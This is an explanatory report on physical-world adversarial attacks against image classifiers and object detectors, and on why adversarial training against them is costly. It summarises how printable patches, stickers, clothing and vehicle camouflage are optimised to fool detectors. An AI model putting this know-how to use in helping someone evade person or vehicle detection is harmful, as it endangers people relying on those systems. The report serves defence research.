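# Why defences against physical-world attacks on image recognition lag: slow attacks, costly adversarial training and the alternatives

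## Physical attacks and adversarial training: the basics

A physical attack on image recognition is a change to a real object or scene, such as a sticker on a road sign or a pattern on a shirt, that makes a system misread what its camera records. It is one kind of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Early research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with digital image files. The standard defence against digital attacks is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks computed against its current weights, but no defence against physical attacks is as well established.

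### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier takes one picture and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. For a cropped photo of a road sign, it might return 0.92 for "stop", 0.05 for "yield" and small amounts for the rest, and the system takes the top entry as its answer. An object detector also locates the objects. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, such as one person at 0.97, another at 0.81 and a bicycle at 0.64. Cars and surveillance cameras need detectors because their images aren't already cropped to individual objects.

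An attacker trying to fool a classifier only has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one, while an attacker facing a person detector usually wants to avoid being detected at all. The common patch attack does this by taking the highest detection score in each image and adjusting the pattern to lower it, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*.

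### From pixels to objects

The most studied digital attack is the l-infinity attack, which can change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. On a scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 lets a pixel at 120 take any value from 112 to 128, and a person will probably not notice the change. The model's output can still change completely, because thousands of tiny changes all push it in the same direction.

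Such an attack needs access to the image file. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, put the dividing line at the camera: a digital attack alters pixels after the camera has formed the image, while a physical attack alters the object, or interferes with the lens, before that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the physical version as

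$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the pattern the attacker computed. $M$ is the manufacturing step, such as printing. $R$ is the camera's re-capture of the result under conditions $c$, which include light, distance and angle. The attacker chooses $\delta$ and the printer but has little control over $c$.

Printing and scanning an image can introduce errors large enough to swamp the small changes made by a digital attack. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face recognition digitally with changes that averaged 1.7 levels per pixel on the face. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error per pixel was 22.9.

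Physical attackers therefore usually do the opposite, changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. An adversarial patch is a confined printed pattern, often a square, whose pixels can differ from the original by any amount. An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, as with clothing or car paint. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as distinct threats, and much of the later evidence depends on that distinction. Researchers often test both in simulation, by pasting a patch into a photo or rendering a clothed figure in 3D. In this report, a physically realizable attack means a simulated attack of this kind that somebody could carry out on a real object.

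Small changes to an image can still fool a model after printing if the attacker accounts for the printing. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary digital attacks with limits of 2 to 16 levels failed once printed and photographed. Attacks that computed their loss from the model's predictions on the photographed printout often reduced accuracy to zero. However, these tests used flat printouts, an easier setting for the attacker than a street.

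The first physical demonstrations came within about eighteen months of each other:

- Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier misread about two thirds of them at a limit of 16, against about a fifth of the clean photos.
- Later in 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames, for about 22 cents each, with which three wearers evaded face recognition at least 80% of the time.
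- Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to read it as a 45 mph speed limit in every lab image and in 84.8% of frames from a moving car.
- Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made one patch for use in any scene, and when they laid it on a table beside a banana, the classifier went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster".

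All four were attacks on classification. According to Zhang and colleagues, printable patches against person detectors began in 2019 with Thys and colleagues' AdvPatch. Hu and colleagues followed in 2022 with AdvTexture, which repeats a pattern over a whole garment so that it works from many angles. Their 2023 attack, AdvCaT, resembles ordinary camouflage.

### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its usual form:

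$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the loss stays small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed.

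Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps along the gradient and then clips back to the allowed change:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

$\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ denotes clipping. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 and seven steps of size 2. One training step works as follows.

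1. Take a batch of images and shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to find, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move each pixel 2 levels in that direction, and pull back any that is now more than 8 from its original value. A pixel that was 120 in the clean image and starts the attack at 117 might climb through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stop at 128.
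4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the loss on them with the *correct* labels, and update the weights once to reduce it.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner loop and step 5 is the outer loop. Each weight update takes eight forward and eight backward passes through the model, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

Step 5 is not obviously legitimate, because the worst change depends on the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment and found that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

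The attack has to be recomputed each time because step 5 changes the weights, and the pixel directions from step 2 were computed for the old ones. The same CIFAR-10 results show how much an attack depends on the weights it was made for. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven-step PGD against its own weights cut that to 50.0%. The same attack, computed against a copy of the network that had gone through ordinary training, cut it only to 86.0%, so those images were barely harder than clean ones and would have made poor training material. A single update changes the weights far less than the difference between those two networks, so an attack presumably loses its effect gradually over many updates. But a fixed set of attacks made before training would not work.

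Training against a weak attack can also fail. A network trained on images from a one-step attack with a large perturbation limit overfitted to those images and had no resistance to PGD.

Even at its best, adversarial training is only partly successful. Under a stronger 20-step attack, the CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly, which its developers called far from satisfactory. The method became the standard because it held up against attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

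### How researchers score attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack achieves its aim. Suppose someone photographs a stop sign from 50 positions, and the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from 40 of them. After stickers are added, the classifier reads the sign as the one the attacker chose from 30 of those 40 positions, so the rate is 75%. Eykholt and colleagues count this way, excluding positions where the classifier misreads the clean sign. For detectors, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector draws no person box with confidence above 0.5 that overlaps the real person by more than half.

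AP50 is a detector's average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. A higher AP50 is better for the defender. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far right, the overlap is 54% and the prediction counts as correct. A shift of 40 pixels reduces the overlap to 43%, which is too low to count.

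To get average precision, go down the detector's boxes from most to least confident. At each correct box, note what share of the boxes so far were correct. Then average over all the people really present, with zero for anyone missed. Say there are four people, and the boxes run correct, correct, wrong, correct. The values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, which gives an AP50 of 69%. Now two of the four put on adversarial shirts, and the list becomes correct, wrong, correct. The values are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, and AP50 falls to 42%. (Benchmarks smooth the calculation slightly.)

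The two measures can give different results. If a detector still boxes a person at confidence 0.3, that detection may count towards AP50, even though the attack has succeeded under the 0.5 confidence threshold.

Either number means little unless we know what the attacker knew about the defence. Suppose a defence blurs any part of the image with very hard edges. A patch made for the undefended model is full of hard edges, so the defence blurs it and the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the blurring can add a penalty for hard edges to the optimisation and print a smoother patch that evades the defence. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised with full knowledge of the defence.

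Zhang and colleagues used patches with edges 1.5 times the usual length to test a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside a detector. The defended detector's average precision stayed above 60% against patches made for the undefended detector, but when the patches were adaptive, it did no better than a detector with no defence.

### Why physical defences lack a recipe

On paper, the move from digital to physical is small. Li and colleagues write adversarial training against patches as the same min-max problem with a mask $M$ added, equal to one inside the patch and zero outside:

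$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta \odot M,\, y)\Big]$$

The limit $\beta$ can be large enough to allow any colour. Yet they found only a few early attempts to train this way, all on classifiers. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier defence against physically realizable attacks that had been tested on more than patches. This overlooks *PBCAT* but is otherwise a fair picture of the field.

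In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that training on PGD, a digital attack, gave limited protection against three of the best-known physical attacks. Part of the reason may be that PGD trains the model on fine, iterative changes. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that such changes were less likely than one-step changes to remain effective after being photographed.

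The obvious remedy, putting real physical attacks into the inner loop, looks impractical because every training image would need a newly computed attack. A pattern that works on a real object has to work on average over many random views, lightings and positions (expectation over transformation, or EOT), and computing one takes far longer than seven PGD steps. The rest of this report examines how much of the lag this computing time explains and the four ways researchers have responded to it.

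Some researchers keep adversarial training but replace the physical attack with a simulated one that is faster to compute, called a proxy attack, as Wu and colleagues did with small adversarial rectangles. Others find the suspicious region at run time and mask or blur it before the image reaches the model. A third group develops certified defences, such as *PatchCleanser* (2021), which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Some also doubt that the threat is as large as attack papers suggest, as in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

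## Why an attack that survives the camera is slow to make

To make a physical attack, an attacker computes the pattern, prints or paints it, photographs the result, and runs the photos through the model. If the photos don't fool the model, the attacker starts again. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) tested stickers meant to make a stop sign read as "turn left ahead". In simulation the stickers worked in 80% of randomly generated views. The researchers then put printed versions on a real stop sign and photographed it outdoors, indoors with the lights on, and indoors with the lights off, taking five photos from each of 14 positions in each setting (210 in total). The attack succeeded in 55.7% of the indoor photos and none of the outdoor ones.

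They traced much of the failure to the pure blue over the letter P, which printed badly and changed in sunlight. Their simulation varied the lighting by gamma correction, which raises each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. Pure blue has red and green at 0 and blue at 1, and gamma correction leaves both values unchanged, so the simulated stickers stayed pure blue in every light. When the researchers darkened the outdoor photos on a computer, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%. A proper repair would have required a better model of light and ink, then a new optimisation, new stickers and another 210 photos. Two other designs, for "speed limit 30" and "pedestrians", needed no repair and succeeded in at least 85.7% of photos in every lighting condition.

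### Averaging over many views

Most of the computing goes into expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary digital attack raises the probability of a wrong class for one fixed image. EOT raises it on average over random versions of the image:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{wrong} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

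$x$ is the object's original appearance and $x'$ the altered version. Each $t$ is one random set of conditions, such as "turned 10 degrees, slightly darker, a metre further away", drawn from a range $T$ that the attacker picks in advance. $P$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. The distance $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. An attacker making a conspicuous patch can drop the second term. To fool a person detector, the attacker instead lowers its average confidence in the person's box over the same range of conditions.

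Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are infinitely many possible views. At each step, the attacker samples some views, runs each one forwards and backwards through the model, and averages the gradients. If four sampled views give gradients of +3, +2, −4 and +1 for one pixel of the pattern, the average is +0.5, so the pixel gets a little brighter. An attacker who had sampled only the third view would have darkened it. Larger samples reduce this back-and-forth between steps but take more computation at each one.

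The number of passes through the model is the number of steps times the number of views per step. Feng and colleagues ran a standard square-patch attack on road signs with 200 steps and 100 views per step, and had to try five positions for the patch, for a total of 100,000 passes per attack. The seven-step PGD attack used in ordinary adversarial training needs seven passes. The patch worked in more than 80% of views for only 4 of 90 pairs of signs. Their own method, which chooses the shape and position of the stickers as it goes, reached that rate for 84 of the 90 pairs, with about 40,000 passes each. Both attacks may still run quickly, because the sign classifier was small and a graphics card can process many views at once.

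Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step for 3D objects. Computing a new view took so much computation that they reused up to 32 of the 40 from the previous step. They also didn't know beforehand which $\lambda$ would make a pattern both effective and discreet, so they tried four values for each of 200 combinations of object and target class, running 800 optimisations to get 200 textures. One of the objects they later 3D-printed, a turtle, was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos.

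The sampled range also has to cover what the object will actually do. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) tested this with clothing, comparing its own attack with earlier ones, including AdvCaT, the camouflage-like pattern from 2023, which the paper calls AdvCamou. With the body in a fixed pose, AdvCaT hid the wearer from the detector it was made for in 97.2% of simulated images. When the pose varied, that fell to 25.5%. The UV-Attack method, which samples body poses as well as cameras, lights and backgrounds, fell only from 98.4% to 85.8%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the AdvCaT figures come from a rival team's adaptation of it to their own simulator, but a plausible reason for the gap is that AdvCaT's optimisation made little allowance for large changes of pose.

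A wider range makes the optimisation harder as well as longer. Athalye and colleagues found that widening the range generally requires a larger change to the object, and that no pattern works if the range is too wide. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems for vehicles. The first is that gradients from similar angles largely repeat each other, while gradients from very different angles can cancel out. The second is that a distant car covers few pixels, so each distant view updates only scattered points of its paintwork. Correcting both problems added 23% to the time per step, but lowered the detector's AP50 on the camouflaged car from 11.8% to 2.2%. AP50 for a car in normal paint was about 90%.

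How long an attack takes to compute depends heavily on what the attacker averages over. The road-sign attacks average over views of one sign. A patch that has to work on anyone, anywhere, must also average over thousands of photos of different people and scenes. The longest computing times come from this second kind of attack, but each run yields a pattern that works on many images.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

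Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and cameras blur fine detail. Many attacks therefore add two penalties to the objective. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, who designed camouflage for cars, write them roughly as

$$L_{smooth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2 + (p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2\Big], \qquad L_{print} = \sum_{i,j}\,\min_{c \in C}\,\lVert p_{i,j}-c\rVert$$

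where $p_{i,j}$ is the colour of one pixel of the pattern, $N$ is the number of pixels and $C$ is the set of colours the printer can make.

The first penalty grows when neighbouring pixels differ. Two neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9 add 0.49 to the sum, while two at 0.5 and 0.6 add 0.01. The second penalty is the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable one. If the closest a printer can get to pure blue, (0, 0, 255), is (20, 40, 160), a pure blue pixel adds 105, and the optimiser will move towards the duller blue unless the bright one helps the attack a great deal.

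Both penalties are quick to compute because they depend only on the pattern and need no pass through the detector. They can still make the search harder by ruling out patterns that would otherwise work. Feng and colleagues tried a printable-colour penalty and found that the limited palette often made good attacks too hard to find. Athalye and colleagues instead treated printing errors as one more random condition in $T$, scaling each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. This keeps the full palette, but the pattern has to survive more variation.

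When Li, Tan and colleagues left out the smoothness penalty, the pattern developed black spots. When they left out the printability penalty, it had bright colours that lost detail in print. In simulation, each penalty alone weakened the attack, raising AP50 from 22.6% with neither penalty to 53.4% with smoothness and 28.1% with printability. Using both strengthened it, lowering AP50 to 8.8%. This is an odd result for two restrictions, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much the penalties weaken an attack.

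### Rendering a texture

A flat patch is easy to simulate because stretching, turning and brightening it are simple operations on pixels. Simulating a texture on a car or a shirt requires a 3D renderer that is differentiable, meaning it can pass gradients from the finished picture back to the texture.

Athalye and colleagues did this by writing the rendering of one view as $Mx + b$. The vector $x$ holds the texture's pixels, $b$ is everything in the view that doesn't depend on the texture, and $M$ records which texture pixels appear at each point of the screen. Suppose brightening a certain screen pixel would help the attack, and $M$ shows that this pixel is a blend of 70% of one texture pixel and 30% of another. The signal to brighten is then passed to the two texture pixels with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This arithmetic is simple, but the renderer has to compute a new $M$ and $b$ for every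 view.

A simple renderer of this kind leaves out shadows and realistic light. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025) designed camouflage for a military truck and added a neural network that learns to make the simple rendering look like the output of Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. They trained the network on 40,625 images for 100 rounds, or about 4.1 million image passes. Optimising the camouflage then took 6 rounds over 18,000 images, or 108,000 image passes. The preparation involved nearly 40 times as many passes as the attack, although passes in the two stages take different amounts of computation, and one trained network can be reused for any number of patterns on the same truck. With much smaller training sets, the network produced visible errors on unfamiliar textures and views.

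Li, Tan and colleagues avoided this preparation by using an existing renderer that can simulate lights and reflective surfaces. The renderer can't bend objects, so they expect the method to work less well on non-rigid ones.

Clothing is the hardest case because the surface folds and the wearer moves. Li, Liang and Xiao fitted a neural model of the body to video of each person. In their comparison, their model rendered one image with edited clothing in under half a second, while three earlier models of this type took about 15 minutes, 2 hours and 5 hours. Their optimisation makes 300 updates to the pattern. If each update needed one edit, the edits alone would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, or 25 days at 2 hours each, so the choice of renderer decides whether the attack is practical.

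### Attacks without access to gradients

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute its gradients. Someone who can only submit images and see the model's answers has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. They change the pattern slightly in a random direction, check whether it works in more views or fewer, and repeat with other directions.

In Feng and colleagues' version, measuring how well a pattern works takes 100 queries, one for each simulated view. Estimating the gradient requires repeating this measurement at the starting point and in ten random directions, which takes about 1,100 queries. An attacker with access to the model would get a more accurate gradient for every pixel from 100 forward and backward passes.

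They first tried adapting an existing digital attack that uses only the model's top answer. Without averaging over views, it used about 920,000 queries per attack, and the results worked in 1.5% of views. With averaging, the results worked in 80% of views, but the attack took nearly 2 million queries and changed 59% of the image. Their purpose-built method averaged 126,000 queries, and its stickers covered 17% of the image and worked in 78% of views.

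Much of this method's query count comes from making the stickers work from many views. When the researchers simulated one view instead of 100 and skipped the step that ranks regions of the sign by importance, the average fell to 572 queries, less than a two-hundredth of the original, but the stickers worked in only 20% of views. Skipping the ranking alone halved the number of queries and barely reduced robustness, so nearly all of the lost robustness came from simulating fewer views.

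Attacks on detectors need similar numbers of queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an earlier patch attack that used up to 110,000 queries, even though the attacker could see the detector's confidence scores. Nobody had yet tested that attack physically. The time an attack takes depends on how quickly the target answers. At ten queries a second, 126,000 queries take three and a half hours, and at one a second they take about a day and a half.

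Some attackers avoid the queries by optimising against a model they own and hoping the pattern transfers to the target. Li, Liang and Xiao's simulated clothing succeeded 98.4% of the time against the detector they optimised it for, but 49.5% against a newer one, YOLOv8. Defenders don't face this problem because they can compute gradients for the model they are training.

### Hours, days or minutes

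Few papers report how long an attack took from start to finish. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement, for a patch designed to hide objects from a YOLOv5 detector. Optimising one patch in the conventional way, over 23,453 photos, took 49.4 hours on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

At the other end, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) used at most 1,000 steps of 16 images each to make its patches, on an older graphics card. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses digital attacks during detector training, reports a total of up to 6.15 seconds per batch, most of it spent computing the attack.

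The table compares these with the attacks described above. An image pass is one forward and backward pass of a single image through the model. The pass counts come from multiplying the published settings, and they exclude preparation such as training a renderer.

| Attack | Hardware | Images and steps | Image passes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital PGD on one small photo, for comparison | – | 7 steps | 7 | – |
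| Digital attack during detector training (*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection*) | H100 | one batch | – | up to 6.15 seconds per batch, including the training step |
| Printed patch (*End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning*) | RTX 2080 Ti | up to 1,000 steps of 16 images | up to 16,000 | – |
| Clothing (Li, Liang and Xiao) | RTX 3090 | 300 steps of 100 scenes, after a separate search for a starting point | 30,000 | – |
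| Car camouflage (Liang and colleagues) | A100 | 20,000 images, 3 rounds | 60,000 | 4 minutes to 2.4 hours (estimate) |
| Square patch on a road sign (Feng and colleagues) | – | 200 steps of 100 views, 5 positions | 100,000 | – |
| Truck camouflage (Dimitriu and colleagues) | – | 18,000 images, 6 rounds | 108,000 | – |
| Car camouflage (Li, Tan and colleagues) | RTX 3090 | 12,500 images, up to 10 rounds | up to 125,000 | – |
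| Conventional patch (Lee and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 23,453 images, probably 200 rounds | about 4.7 million | 49.4 hours (measured) |

The estimate for Liang and colleagues uses their measured time per step, which was 0.1163 seconds for the forward and backward pass plus 0.0263 seconds for their own corrections. They don't say how many images each step included when they timed it. The computing would take 2.4 hours with one image per step (60,000 steps), or about 4 minutes with 40, the largest number they tested (1,500 steps).

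The printed patches in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* were probably quick to make too. A thousand steps at 0.1163 seconds each take about two minutes. If the older card and different detectors made each step ten times slower, the total would be only about 20 minutes.

"Hours to days" is therefore a fair description of some attacks and an exaggeration for others. The two-day patch was slow because it used nearly 80 times as many image passes as the car camouflage. Each pass took only about 0.04 seconds, if the patch did run for the 200 rounds in Lee and colleagues' optimisation schedule. It is unclear how many of those passes were necessary, since nobody seems to have published the success rate of the same patch after two, ten and fifty hours.

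Making and filming the object can easily take longer than the computing. The stickers in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* were printed on a $35,000 print-shop printer. Li, Liang and Xiao had their pattern printed on fabric and made into long-sleeved tops and trousers. They then filmed the clothes indoors in three places and outdoors at 10 am, 2 pm and 6 pm, so the outdoor filming alone spanned eight hours. Citing limited time and budget, Li, Tan and colleagues used a 1:24 scale model car. They cut out printed camouflage, stuck it on the car and took 100 photos of each of five patterns.

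Test conditions are also hard to repeat. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached a person with a patch on an A4 sheet. They kept the car, camera, person, road and time of day the same, but warned that they still couldn't strictly control the environment.

A good result in simulation doesn't guarantee a good one on camera. Li, Tan and colleagues' camouflage cut a YOLOv5 detector's AP50 to 8.8% in simulation but only to 44.2% on the model car. The two tests used different images, so printing doesn't account for the whole gap, but an attacker who needed the lower figure would have to repeat the design, printing and filming. A defender who trains on simulated attacks can skip the printing and filming, so only the computing time matters for adversarial training.

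### Faster generators

Lee and colleagues timed the conventional way of making a patch to compare it with their faster method, incremental patch generation. Their method optimises the patch on a random sample of about 550 photos instead of all 23,453. It saves the result, draws a new sample and continues from the current patch, so one long run produces many different patches. They made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each, which is about 11 times faster than the conventional method. With samples of 250 photos, the time fell to 2.1 hours per patch.

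The faster patches are weaker. The conventional patch had an attack success rate of 66.9%, against 60.0% for the incremental ones and 57.9% for those made from the smaller samples. However, these patches were large enough to hide objects simply by covering them. The researchers used random noise to check for this effect, and in a related test it scored 52.5%. The conventional patch beat that by 14 percentage points, and the incremental ones by 7.5 to 10 points, depending on which of the paper's two measurements is used. On that comparison, the faster method loses between a third and a half of the conventional patch's advantage over noise. All the tests were digital, so how well the patches would survive printing is also unknown.

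Starting from a finished texture also saves time. Li, Liang and Xiao found that a texture made for one person also worked on another. For the real clothes, they adjusted an existing texture in 100 rounds instead of the full 300.

A more radical approach is to train a second neural network to produce attacks directly. Training takes a while, but afterwards each attack needs only a quick run of the generator. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes such a generator, called Tricker, for digital attacks on software that spots AI-made images. Its training took under 2.5 hours on average. The number of attacks after which it saves time overall is

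$$N = \frac{T_{train}}{t_{iterative} - t_{generator}}$$

where $T_{train}$ is the training time and the two $t$ values are the times per attack with and without the usual step-by-step optimisation. If optimising one image took 10 seconds and the generator took almost no time, 2.5 hours of training would pay off after about 900 images. The more expensive the target model is to run backwards, the sooner that point comes.

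A generator could save much more time on physical attacks, where each optimisation can take hours. But Tricker's images don't have to survive being printed and photographed, and a generator whose images did would need the same averaging over views during its own training. The closest precedent for patches is Vax-a-Net (2020), which covers only classification. As Lee and colleagues describe it, Vax-a-Net trains a patch generator and an image classifier together. This keeps the attacks matched to the classifier's changing weights, as in ordinary adversarial training.

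## The case that cost is the obstacle

Training a model on physical attacks takes more computation than attacking it, because the defender needs a new pattern for every image each time training returns to it, while an attacker needs only one. Several researchers give this as a main reason why physical defences lag. Wei and colleagues write that the computing overhead of training on patches limits its large-scale use in the real world, and in *PBCAT* Li and colleagues call the computation needed to extend earlier patch-training methods to object detectors "prohibitive".

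The total computing time is a simple product:

$$C = N \times E \times t$$

$N$ is the number of training images, $E$ is the number of epochs (full passes through the training set), and $t$ is the time per attack. MS-COCO, a standard dataset for object detectors, has 118,287 training images. If an attack that still works when photographed takes one hour on one GPU (graphics card), a single epoch needs 118,287 GPU-hours, or about 13.5 GPU-years. Li and colleagues train for 48 epochs, which would bring the total to 648 GPU-years, or 81 years on the eight cards they used. A company with 1,000 cards would still need about eight months to train a single model.

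Slow attacks make adversarial training slow even on small datasets. Wu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on 3,509 images, each 32 pixels square. At an hour per attack, one epoch of adversarial training would take about 146 GPU-days, and the five epochs they used for their own method would take two GPU-years.

The one-hour figure is an assumption, since the computing times in the previous section ranged from about two minutes to two days. At two minutes per attack, one epoch of MS-COCO would take 164 GPU-days, and 48 epochs about 22 GPU-years. To finish 48 epochs in a month on eight GPUs, each attack would have to take less than four seconds.

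A classifier trained on quick, weak attacks can still fail against stronger ones. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on patches that took 25 steps to compute. It got 16.7% of images wrong against new 25-step patches and 57.2% wrong against patches optimised for 1,000 steps. An attacker can easily run 40 times as many steps for one patch, but a defender would have to run them for every training image.

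### Stored attacks

Computing the attacks once, before training, and reusing them in every epoch would cut the 648 GPU-years to 13.5. But stored attacks go out of date as training changes the weights.

A network that sees the same stored patterns 48 times may also learn to ignore those and remain just as vulnerable to new ones. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, warn of this problem in earlier methods that trained on fixed or rarely updated patterns.

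Their own experiments tested a milder case, in which the pattern kept changing. They trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photos in 200 classes, using a single patch that they adjusted slightly at every training step. The classifier scored 41% against patches optimised from random noise, but only 9% against the strongest attack they tried. Training with 1,000 changing patches raised that worst-case score to 53%, compared with 2% for an ordinary classifier.

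Those two training methods differed in more than the number of patches. Metzen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a traffic-light detector, changing only the number of patches. Training on ten patches gave a mean average precision under attack of 0.27, while training on one gave 0.17. Without an attack, the score was 0.41 in both cases. A stored set of 118,287 patterns would be far more varied than ten patches, so these results don't prove that training on it would fail, but its patterns wouldn't be updated as the model changed.

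Rao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they varied the patch's position. They trained a German traffic sign classifier on patches that were freshly computed but always in the same place. It made errors on 3.0% of images when the attacker put the patch there and on 85.6% when the attacker put it elsewhere. The 3.0% is partly due to the place itself, where an ordinary classifier made errors on only 12.5% of images.

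A compromise is to store patches and keep updating them. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the next patch can start from the last version. Metzen and colleagues needed only five further attack steps each time, whereas the attacks they used for testing ran for 2,500 steps of 64 images. Training took about two days on one GPU, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. That is about four times as long, which is hardly prohibitive, at least for small images.

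### Passes per training step

For detectors, the argument about cost rests partly on a count that Li and colleagues made of the passes through the network needed for each training step. They compared their own method with three earlier ones, using four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of objects in the image that receive a patch.
- $k$ is the number of steps spent optimising the pattern.
- $t$ is the number of candidate positions tried.
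- $p$ is the number of candidate patches compared.

The table applies their formulas to settings from the original papers.

| Method | Passes per training step | Settings | One object | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-optimised training (Rao and colleagues) | $n \times k \times (1+t)$ | $k=25$, $t=4$ | 125 | 875 |
| Rectangle-based training (Wu and colleagues) | $n \times (t+k)$ | $t=30$, $k=50$ | 80 | 560 |
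| Meta-training (Metzen and colleagues) | $n \times (p+1)$ | $p=5$ | 6 | 42 |
| PBCAT (Li and colleagues) | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

Location-optimised training tries moving the patch in four directions after every step, so the number of passes is the number of positions multiplied by the number of steps. Rectangle-based training first finds a good position with a plain grey rectangle and then optimises the pattern there, so the two numbers are added instead. With 30 positions and 50 steps, it needs 80 passes for each object, or 560 for an image with seven objects. PBCAT needs no extra passes because the backward pass that updates the weights also supplies the gradient for the attack.

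PBCAT took 44 hours to train a detector on eight GPUs. With 560 times as many passes, training on the same GPUs would take nearly three years.

However, Li and colleagues estimated these figures theoretically and did not run the rival methods on a detector. Some of the estimates look too high. Testing a position takes only a forward pass, which is quicker than a forward and backward pass. Multiplying everything by the number of objects also assumes that each patch must be optimised separately. One backward pass gives gradients for every pixel in the image, so the same 50 steps could improve all seven patches at once. Even if each object still needed its own 30 position tests, the total would fall from 560 to 260.

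The estimate for meta-training is too low for Metzen and colleagues' classifier and too high for their traffic-light detector. They report that the classifier needed 11 forward and 6 backward passes per training step, because each chosen patch goes through five steps of improvement. The detector needed only four of each, however many lights were in the scene, because it placed a single patch in each image. The detector also doesn't fit Li and colleagues' description of the earlier methods as work on classifiers.

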